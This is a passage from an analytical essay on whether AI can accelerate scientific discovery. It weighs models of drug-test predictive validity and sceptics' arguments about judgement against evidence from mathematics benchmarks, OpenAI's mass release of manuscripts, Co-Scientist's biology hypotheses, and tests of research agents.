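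Over the same decades, the tools for finding drugs improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Reading DNA has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Testing a library of compounds against a protein costs a tenth of what it did in the mid-1990s.

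The formula for a project with slow steps can't explain this. If some steps get faster and cheaper while the others stay the same, the gain may be disappointing, but drugs should not become a hundred times more expensive. Drug candidates are also more likely to fail in clinical trials than they were in the 1970s. Something must have got worse, and Scannell and Bosley think it was predictive validity, which is how closely test results, for example in cells or mice, match what happens in patients.

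Their model gives every candidate two scores. One is how well it does in the test. The other is how well it would do in patients, which nobody learns until the end. Both scores follow a bell curve and count standard deviations above or below the average candidate. The correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity: zero for a useless test and one for a perfect one. A company keeps only the candidates with the best test scores, and the more candidates it can screen, the choosier it can be. A candidate that scores y on the test will on average score

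$$E[R \mid Y = y] = \rho\,y$$

in patients, where Y is the test score and R the score in patients.

Suppose the company keeps the top one in 10,000 candidates, which average about 4.0 on the test. If ρ is 0.4, they average 1.6 in patients, because much of a very high score on a weak test comes from luck, or from properties that matter in a dish but not in a body. If the company screens ten times as many candidates and keeps the top one in 100,000, the average test score rises only to about 4.5, because very high scores are so rare, and the average score in patients rises by 0.2. If the company instead improves the test, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5, the average score in patients rises by 0.4.

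If one candidate in a hundred is good enough to work in patients, the model gives the following shares of good candidates among those the company keeps.

| Predictive validity of the test | Keeping the top 1 in 10,000 | Keeping the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% |

The company would have to screen about 80 times as many candidates to get from 21% to 35% by screening alone. If the test's correlation is only 0.1, screening ten times as many candidates achieves almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley find that over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than a tenfold increase in screening. They suspect that many people in drug research would regard a difference of 0.1 as small, if they could detect it at all.

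Running several mediocre tests in a row doesn't make up for the lack of a good one either. In another of their examples, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A perfect test would find one good candidate for every ten screened. A single test with a validity of 0.9 would have to screen 14 to find one. Two tests in a row at 0.7 would have to screen 33, and three at 0.6 would have to screen 70, because each of these tests wrongly rejects some good candidates. The single strong test also lets through a smaller share of bad candidates.

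Scannell and Bosley suggest that validity fell because good tests fall out of use once they succeed. Where a test predicts well what happens in patients, companies find effective drugs and move on to diseases for which the tests are bad. They keep using the bad tests because they have no others. In the period of great discoveries in the mid-twentieth century, doctors often tried new compounds more or less directly on patients. They tested few compounds, and often badly by modern standards, but results from patients are an excellent guide to how a drug will work in patients. Managers may also have contributed to the fall, since it is easy to report how many compounds a laboratory has screened, whereas the validity of a new test is an educated guess.

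This explanation fits the facts, but nobody has measured the average validity of drug tests over sixty years, and Scannell and Bosley present it as a hypothesis. Their model shows that a modest decline in validity could have cancelled out huge gains in speed, but not that the decline happened. Other causes probably contributed. A new drug has to improve on the good ones that already exist, which the 2012 paper called the "better than the Beatles" problem, and regulators have become more cautious. Approvals have also picked up since about 2012. Scannell and Bosley attribute this to better tests for some cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. That supports their theory, but it also means that Eroom's law need not continue to hold.

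Under this model, automated science would help little if machines mainly produced more candidates. Drug companies already had far more candidates, and drugs still became more expensive. But with the numbers in the table, an AI system that raised the validity of a test from 0.4 to 0.6 would do as much good as screening more than 20,000 times as many candidates. It would also make extra candidates more useful, since screening more of them helps most when the test is good. So even in the sceptics' model, intelligence could remove the limit by improving the tests.

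In a later paper, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues explain that a test's validity is difficult to measure before a project succeeds or fails in patients, so a machine that tried to improve its tests would have to learn from outcomes that arrive years later. Scannell and Bosley estimate that only about 1,000 drug molecules have been approved, so the machine would have few successes to learn from. They also warn against calling a test valid because it agrees with other tests. In their model, adding a second test that largely repeats the first but is a poor guide to results in patients can even lower the share of good candidates. A program trained to predict the results of mouse studies could save months of work and spare many mice, but it would be unlikely to predict what happens in patients any better than the mouse studies do.

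### Asking a question nobody has asked

When tests are slow, the choice of which ideas to test matters more. Google DeepMind remarks that most scientists already have plenty of ideas and struggle to know which to pursue. The argument that human judgement keeps discovery slow starts from this difficulty, and it would apply even if experiments were instant.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the argument in 2025 in *The Einstein AI model*, a reply to Amodei. Wolf had been an excellent student, always able to see where the professor was heading and what the exam would ask. When he began a doctorate, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher, because he couldn't invent what wasn't in a book and found it hard to question what he had learned. He concludes that great scientists are not just better versions of good students. Copernicus, for example, proposed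 that the Earth goes round the Sun against nearly everything he had been taught. Wolf thinks current AI models resemble the good student. If developers carry on as they are, he expects a country of "yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's country of geniuses.

Wolf blames the tests developers use to measure progress, such as FrontierMath, whose questions are extremely hard but have answers that somebody already knows. He also isn't impressed by "move 37", the startling move that the program AlphaGo played against a human champion at the board game Go, because it was still an excellent answer to a question set by the rules. He thinks inventing a game as good as Go would be closer to what Einstein did, a comparison Fortune (2025) reports him making again a few months later. As a better test, he suggests giving a model only what people knew before some recent discovery and seeing whether it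 starts asking the right questions.

Wolf agrees with Amodei that a very small number of discoveries account for most progress, and also uses CRISPR as an example. Amodei blames its late use in gene editing on a shortage of talent. Wolf thinks the delay shows how rarely anyone asks whether something everyone understands could be something else entirely. If he is right, a million more good students would not have helped. The example can't show which of them is right, because nobody knows how many able people looked at CRISPR and missed the idea.

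Wolf's account also overlooks how hard it is to know what to doubt. A program that doubted every textbook would be easy to build, but it would nearly always be wrong. Doubting the right thing is rare, and researchers usually have to run tests to find out whether a doubt was justified. Bolder machines would therefore add to the backlog of experiments, unless they were also better at guessing which of their unorthodox ideas might be true. Parts of the essay are also out of date. Wolf wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, which is harder to maintain now that Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist has proposed a hypothesis that a London laboratory had taken most of a decade to work out.

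Judgement is needed again when the result comes in. Musslick and colleagues give the example of Alexander Fleming, who found one of his dishes of bacteria contaminated with mould. A system that automatically discards failed runs would have thrown the dish away, but Fleming noticed that the mould was killing the bacteria, which led to the first antibiotic, penicillin.

Software that designs experiments has a related weakness. It looks for the most informative experiment among those people have described to it, but a new direction in research often needs a kind of experiment they haven't described. The software can even choose worse experiments if it relies on a wrong theory. Musslick and colleagues cite simulation studies in which researchers learned more from experiments picked at random than from experiments picked with the help of a theory. They expect language models to suggest variables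 that nobody had listed, though perhaps also to rediscover much that people already know.

### More papers and no more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI might slow science as a whole even while it helps individual scientists. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but progress, which is harder to measure, has stayed level or slowed by the available measures. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox. One study finds that the number of papers that change the direction of their field has stayed roughly constant while the total has grown rapidly. The share of Nobel Prizes awarded for discoveries less than twenty years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% by 2015.

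None of these measures is very good, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. The measure of papers that change their field relies on citation patterns and doesn't count AlphaFold as one. The age of Nobel-winning work may have risen because committees recognise discoveries later. Still, it would be odd if so many imperfect measures all failed to show a 500-fold increase in progress.

One explanation is that the growing number of papers itself slows discovery. A scientist can read only so many. If her field publishes 1,000 a year and she reads 200, a new idea has a one in five chance of reaching her. At 10,000 a year, it has a one in fifty chance, and she is likely to fall back on papers that everybody already cites. Universities also reward scientists for publishing often, so a risky project that may yield one paper in five years is a poor choice for them. If this is right, using AI to write more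 papers would not remove the cause of the delay.

The extra research that AI produces might also contain many mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor found that errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before language models became common. According to another review, which covered over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID with AI, none of the tools was useful in a clinic. Scientists rarely check each other's code, so such errors can last for years.

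The bottleneck in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the attention of human readers, but machines can read everything. If machines could also tell which of 10,000 papers mattered, they would ease that bottleneck as well as help produce more papers. They can also look for errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor would like developers to work on that instead of more tools for summarising the literature. Their argument is therefore strongest against the way scientists and companies use AI now. A commenter on the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point, saying that the people who promise a century of progress in a decade are talking about future systems very unlike the models of July 2025.

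Narayanan and Kapoor have a deeper worry that AI might keep bad theories alive by improving their predictions without explaining anything better. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions very well. When a prediction failed, they improved the fit by adding an epicycle, a small circle on top of the planet's main path. No gain in accuracy, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, would have led these astronomers to put the Sun in the middle. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might be superb at producing the modern equivalent of epicycles, and cite an experiment in which a model trained on ten million planetary orbits learned to predict orbits very well without learning the law of gravity.

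Copernicus's system also needed epicycles, and Kepler's ellipses later made the Sun-centred picture both simpler and more accurate. Accuracy did matter in the end, but somebody had to prefer the theory before it was clearly better at predicting. Musslick and colleagues likewise say that the choice between scientific models can come down to personal preference, which is hard to specify as a goal for a machine.

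Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that AI could solve the famous problems in one field after another, leaving nobody with a reason to learn the subject and understand the explanations. Something similar happened in the study of foliations, a topic in geometry, when the mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems that other mathematicians began to leave. He thought plenty of interesting questions remained, but his proofs were hard to follow and there was little credit left to earn by understanding them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that human understanding matters less in weather forecasting, where people mostly want to know whether it will rain.

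### Believing that one understands

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, go further, arguing that scientists may not notice what they are losing. Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, reviewed recent papers by scientists and identified four roles that people hope AI will play. An "Oracle" reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a "Surrogate" replaces data that are hard to collect, such as data from human volunteers, a "Quant" analyses data too large for people to handle, and an "Arbiter" judges papers and grant proposals. In each role, AI appeals to scientists because it seems faster and less biased than they are.

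They argue that this appeal exposes scientists to three illusions. A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may believe she understands why it happens. Researchers in a field may believe they are testing every plausible hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit AI tools. And scientists may think a tool is neutral when it reflects the views of its makers and of the people who wrote its training data.

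The evidence for the first illusion is fairly direct, though it comes mostly from outside science. In several experiments, people who looked up explanations on the internet overestimated their own knowledge, as if they had mistaken access to an explanation for understanding it. Students who answered test questions with the help of AI also overestimated how much they knew.

Research questions have narrowed before. When psychologists moved their studies online because it was cheap, they began to rely more on asking people what they do and less on watching them do it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of six fields by Hao and colleagues, who found that papers using AI were more likely to solve known problems than to raise new ones. According to The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, the study has since appeared in Nature, and its title includes the claim that AI tools "contract science's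 focus". Such a comparison can't easily show that AI causes the narrowing, since scientists who work on well-defined problems with plenty of data may have more use for AI.

Messeri and Crockett think better models would not cure these illusions, because the problem is how people trust the models. A more convincing model might make the problem worse. A sufficiently original machine would refute Wolf's argument, but not theirs. Their argument is mainly about human understanding and the variety of research, however, and it leaves open how fast science would go. Scientists under these illusions could still produce vaccines that work, as long as somebody tested them, but they would have more trouble if a vaccine stopped working and nobody knew why it had worked before.

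### Cannot judge, cannot yet judge, should not judge

Writers on this subject often confuse three claims: that machines can't exercise scientific judgement, that they can't do it yet, and that people should keep it for themselves. For example, Fleming noticing the dying bacteria in his dish is a good example of human judgement, but it doesn't show that a machine could never have noticed them, let alone that a machine shouldn't be allowed to.

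Few of the sceptics argue that machines can never judge, though some of their arguments suggest it. One is that nobody understands how scientists make discoveries, so nobody could write a program that does the same. Musslick and colleagues reply that engineers built aeroplanes that fly better than birds without copying the way birds flap, and that language models write fluently although no one has a full theory of how people produce language. The example of language models also helps answer the complaint that nobody can define a good question, since the models learned to write from examples without anyone having to define good prose. It is less certain that the scientific record contains enough examples of good judgement, because it mostly preserves the questions that worked.

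Another argument comes from the theory of computation. Musslick and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that finding the true theory in cognitive science may be intractable, meaning the calculation would take impossibly long even with unlimited data. If so, it is intractable for human brains too, yet scientists get by with theories that are good enough, and machines could do the same. The arguments that machines could never acquire judgement seem weak, though this doesn't prove that they will.

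The claim that machines can't judge yet is much easier to defend, and it is the one Wolf makes, since he qualifies his argument with "if we just continue on current trends". The people who build the machines agree with much of it. Google DeepMind says that calibrating agents' confidence in open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem. It also describes a trade-off in which agents tuned for caution tend towards what is already well known, while agents tuned for originality are wrong more often. Vivek Natarajan, who works on Co-Scientist, points out that one invented claim on page ten can ruin a whole piece of work, and that it may take an expert to spot it.

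Advocates reply that anyone who says "yet" has conceded the main point, since the forecasts are about future machines. They can add that machines with only average judgement might still be very useful if people supplied the rest, or if results were easy to check, as they often are in mathematics. Both replies seem fair, but the second is no longer a case for replacing the researcher. As long as people have to supply the judgement, the time they take limits the whole process. How long that will last is an open empirical question, as Musslick and colleagues say of automation in general, and an answer based on today's models may be wrong in a year.

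Testing a machine cannot settle whether people should keep making the judgements in research. Musslick and colleagues doubt that people should hand over the choice of questions. They also distinguish basic science, where human understanding may be worth more than better predictions, from applied science, where the case for automation is stronger. They describe a "paradox of automation", in which human overseers matter more as an automated system becomes more efficient, because an error can spread a long way before anyone steps in. The paradox would disappear if the system never made mistakes, but nobody expects that.

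An advocate can accept much of this. People could decide that they want a cure for malaria more than a better sweetener and leave the rest to machines. Suppose the decisions people keep for themselves take up 5% of a project's time today. If machines did everything else instantly, the project would go twenty times as fast, which is twice the speed-up that Amodei predicts. Reserving more decisions for people would make patients wait longer for treatments.

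A committee chooses a question once, but if people insist on understanding every result, their reading grows in proportion to the number of results. In mathematics, Alex Davies of Google DeepMind can imagine machines making the discoveries while people try to understand them and decide what to work on next. His colleague Luong thinks automated checking will have to become standard because people won't keep up.

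## Can AI choose the questions and judge the answers?

Scientists solve problems set by others, but they also propose hypotheses, choose what to work on, and judge whether a result is right and worth having. A machine could be very good at solving set problems and poor at the rest, which is roughly what Wolf meant by a good student. Mathematics offers the best evidence because it doesn't require slow experiments, such as growing cells, and a computer can check many of the answers.

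### Solving problems that people have set

FrontierMath, Wolf's example of a test with known answers, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the test's hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Only fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to tell strong models apart. Wolf's objection to such tests still applies, because a person thought of every question.

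Problems that nobody has solved are a harder test. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of them. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 open ones that he considered significant and difficult. Anyone who solved one could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

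Astra's budget was larger than Epoch intended. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch used those of an older model that cost about half as much. According to the paper on the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the attempts that ran out of money had actually spent $545 to $572. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but Epoch didn't count it because solving it had cost $405.

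Epoch then let Astra try again with more money and different set-ups. In total, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

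The costs in the table exclude failed attempts. With those included, the total was over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved. Astra solved two of the problems every time, so those successes were hardly luck, but most of the other 63 remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

The score of two in 68 probably understates how often Astra can find a proof, because writing one in Lean can be a large task in itself. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, its proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the 18-page version could cite. The benchmark's problems are also being solved quickly. Epoch's results page, also called *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

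First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Its organisers collect problems from researchers who have solved them but not yet published the answers, so no model can have seen the answers. The first batch, in early 2026, was not formally graded. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, estimated that AI solved six to eight of the ten problems (Johnson 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). But OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people.

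The organisers ran the second batch, in June, more strictly. Two or three referees graded each answer without knowing which of four systems had produced it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

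The third batch followed in October, with new problems and a different scoring rule. Each system had 24 hours and one try. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that these scores can't be combined with the earlier ones to measure a trend. It also notes that every problem had a solution of at most twelve pages, so the test excludes questions that need a long new theory.

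Terence Tao, who worked on one of the second-batch systems, told Johnson that human experts are like mountain climbers who patiently scout the terrain, and he contrasted climbing with jumping. Some newer systems work more like climbers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Pharos, a system in which many copies of GPT-6 Astra prove small facts and build on one another's results. Three mathematicians wanted an algebraic proof of a known theorem in geometry, the Miyaoka–Mori criterion. GPT-6 Astra Pro, used through its ordinary web page, failed even after many rounds of guidance. Pharos found a proof in just under 20 hours without human help.

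Pharos established 273 facts while searching for the proof, and the final version uses four of them. A machine can get through that much wasted work, which a person could not, as long as it can tell which of its facts are true. When experts gave Pharos hints at the start about where to look, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes. The hints saved about 40% of the time on this one problem, but Pharos still found the proof within a day without them.

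Mathematicians had nevertheless decided that the theorem deserved another proof. *First Proof* (2026), the project's founding paper, calls proving well-formed statements a first step and says that AI also needs to be evaluated on the higher-level tasks of research, including choosing the question.

### Who posed the problems behind 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, and some claim major advances, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

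If the model had chosen the problems itself, the release would be important evidence about judgement. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* quotes the files as stating that the model "was posed roughly 4,000 problems", which does not specify who posed them. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspected the model had come up with some of the questions, because these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

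Even if the model posed some of the problems, people chose which results to release. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts are the results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish. The release contains roughly one family of results for every eleven problems posed. Judging how well the model chooses questions would require the full list of problems, including the dull ones and the failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve, which number in the thousands by the company's count.

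Sutherland also doubts OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he recommends treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI had not published its prompts, and a good prompt can contain a lot of a mathematician's judgement.

Checking began at once. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew one manuscript with a sign error and two others that depended on it, and revised fourteen more. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but it reflects only the errors found by then. About a third of the results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column. By late November,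 about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. The rest still need human review or further work in Lean.

Some of those readers struggled. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

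Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This is one reader's opinion of a small sample, but if it is typical, the system that chose these results (the model, OpenAI's staff or both) was much better at finding true statements than at finding ones that experts care about.

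Choosing many poor questions is a small problem for an AI when each answer takes three hours of computing, because it can try thousands. But people have to pick out the good ones, and in sciences with slow experiments, laboratories would also have to spend time testing the poor ones.

### Checking a proof and judging its worth

Machines have recently become much better at checking whether a proof is right. Until 2026, experts took a very long time to turn an ordinary proof into a formal one, written in a language such as Lean, and AI did it badly. In May that year, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the results contained many errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that many AI agents working together had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and outside experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic said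 it could do the same in 30 hours.

The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof so long that nobody had understood all of it. The company says that along the way it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers, which human referees had missed. On the narrow question of whether a proof is valid, machines can already replace and improve on some human judgement. Formal checking would also relieve much of the "proof indigestion" that Google DeepMind's Luong expects.

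People still have to judge some things about a valid Lean proof, such as whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. AI translated 18 of Epoch's 68 statements into Lean, so Bloom had to read each one to check that it was faithful. The proof that Lean checks may also differ from the one that people read. In September, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The result is probably true, but a mathematician who reads the paper to find out why may be reading a different argument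 from the one Lean checked.

Where no formal proof exists, a system has to detect when its own answer is wrong. First Proof's third batch tested this by scoring each answer from −1 to 1, so that a bad proof was worse than none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems. This probably saved the referees some work, but only three of the five answers it submitted were correct. Only Siege's results allow this comparison, and five answers are too few to show how reliably it detects its own errors.

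Deciding whether a result is new is harder still, partly because people do it badly too. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published papers that already contained the solutions, but the people describing its work mistook the solutions for new ones. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom's website had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

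A result can be true and new without being worth having. Williams told Johnson that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, which is probably not an interesting question. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, made a similar point in June. He said he solves a problem as part of a broader programme, "and these models don't have broader agendas". Bubeck has reason to praise the models, so his remark carries some weight, though he made it before the October release.

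### Hypotheses in biology

A hypothesis in biology can look excellent and still be wrong, so the best evidence comes from tested hypotheses. The two best-known cases involve Co-Scientist, Google's system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria by building a protein shell like a virus's. The shell lacks the tail that a virus needs to get its DNA into a bacterium. The group wanted to know how the same pieces of DNA could turn up in many species. After years of work, they found that the shells attach to tails from different viruses, each suited to different bacteria. Before they published this, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days, it gave five hypotheses and ranked the correct one first.

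Critics pointed out that Penadés and his colleagues had already published a paper in 2023 showing that the shells take tails from viruses. Co-Scientist still had to infer that tails from different viruses would explain the spread between species, but this was a much shorter step than "a decade of work in two days" suggests. Penadés has acknowledged that the pieces were all in print, though scattered, and still thinks that putting them together was impressive. Combining known facts is part of research, but the group had supplied the question, and they knew from years of work that it was a good one. This is also a single case, and nobody knows how many other laboratories tried something similar and got no useful result.

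Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, tested suggestions from Co-Scientist without knowing the results in advance. He was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, by changing which genes are active in liver cells. Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of drug, and Peltz picked two more from his own reading. He tried them on small clumps of liver tissue grown in a dish. Two of the system's three suggestions reduced the scarring, and neither of his did.

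This is a fairer test, because a person competed with the machine and the answer was unknown. But it involved only five candidates. If two of the five were going to work, random choice would have put both among the system's three about 30% of the time. The drugs also worked in a dish, which doesn't always predict what happens in patients. The experiment shows that Co-Scientist can suggest drugs worth testing, but it gives little evidence about whether the system chooses better than an expert.

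A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell who had an idea. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, some of the apparent discovery may have been knowledge that the researchers had given Claude. Claude could still have added a step that the group had missed. Outsiders could settle this only by comparing the full record of the conversations with what the group knew at the time.

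OpenAI faces a similar complaint in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, allege that the company had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. In both cases, the company promoting the model also controls most of the evidence.

### Whole research projects

A machine that replaced the researcher would have to do all of these jobs in turn, deciding after each result what to do next. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave AI agents the central question of each. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work.

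The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar outcome when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can be a capable engineer and a poor researcher, but it rests on only two papers, and the graders may have favoured answers that resembled their own. Stronger models have also come out since July. However, the agents failed even though experts had made the test easier by giving them a question good enough for NeurIPS.

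The Japanese company Sakana AI has tried ordinary peer review instead. Its AI Scientist comes up with an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. In 2025, Sakana submitted three such papers to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

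One of the three papers was accepted, but Sakana's staff had chosen those three from a larger number that the system wrote. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and Sakana thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Kirgis and colleagues distrust this kind of test because reviewers are overworked and their verdicts are partly random, so a system that writes many mediocre papers will eventually get one accepted.

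In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, and its staff still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

An intervention could be anything from fixing a password to telling the system that it was on the wrong track. If most were of the second kind, people were supplying the judgement in question. But even an intern who needs frequent correction can save a researcher a lot of time, so the figure is a stronger argument against calling such a system a scientist than against calling it useful.

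### What scientists study when they use AI

Besides testing what AI systems can do alone, researchers have used publication records to study what happens when scientists use them. The largest such study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), in which Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify the papers that had used AI, from early machine learning to recent language models. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

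For science as a whole, the result was less encouraging. Research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws researchers towards areas that already have plenty of data.

The figures for individual scientists don't isolate the effect of AI, because people who adopt new tools early may be more ambitious or better funded, or may work in bigger teams. If the scientists who took up AI would have published twice as many papers as others anyway, AI would account for only a 1.5-fold increase. The narrowing may likewise reflect which scientists take up AI. Separating these explanations would require something close to an experiment, such as a funder giving AI tools to some laboratories by lottery. Most of the papers also date from before AI agents could propose a research project.

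*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds a more favourable pattern. Papers that use AI tend to be more novel, both in how they combine existing ideas and in the new content they introduce, and are cited more often. These links vary with how researchers use AI, and the links to new content and citations are strongest when researchers adapt the methods to their own field. This is consistent with Hao and colleagues' findings, because papers can each contain something new and still crowd into a few areas. But this study also reports associations, and its measures of novelty are indirect.

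A 4.63% narrowing in the range of topics is small next to a threefold difference in output. If AI really caused both, most topics would still get far more attention than before. The greater worry is that the questions outside that range might include one that would lead to a discovery as important as CRISPR, and neither study can measure missed discoveries.

### What would show good judgement

AI systems can now solve many of the mathematics problems people give them, including some that had defeated experts, and they can check formal proofs more thoroughly than human referees. They can also do most of the engineering in a machine-learning project. There is promising evidence that they propose good hypotheses in biology, but it comes from a few cases in which people had chosen the question. There is no clean evidence that they can choose important problems or tell which results matter. The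 October manuscripts might provide some if OpenAI revealed where the questions came from.

This evidence is lacking partly because choices of problem are hard to test. Answers to a set problem are easy to grade, but it may take decades to learn whether a problem was worth choosing. Wolf's test avoids this delay by hiding a past discovery from the model. But hints of the discovery can slip into the training data, and the person running the test already knows which questions to look for. A few striking matches would show little unless the tester also counted the model's bad questions.

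A better test would have a machine and a group of experts each draw up a list of research proposals from the same information. Both lists would be public and fixed in advance, and nobody would remove the machine's bad ideas. Laboratories would then carry out the proposals without knowing where each came from, and other experts would judge the results, also blind. The laboratories should include some proposals that the machine ranked low, to test whether its ranking is informative. The most important result would be the correlation between the ranking and the eventual value of the work, which is the same quantity that Scannell and Bosley call predictive validity in a drug test.

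The test would have to be large. If 20% of the experts' proposals and 30% of the machine's led to something valuable, the machine would have a very useful advantage, but by the usual statistical standards the test would need nearly 300 proposals from each side to have a good chance of detecting it. In mathematics, a company that can put 4,000 problems to a model could run such a test now, and it would mainly take up the judges' time. In biology, the test would require carrying out about 600 experiments.

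## Can experiments be automated, predicted or skipped?

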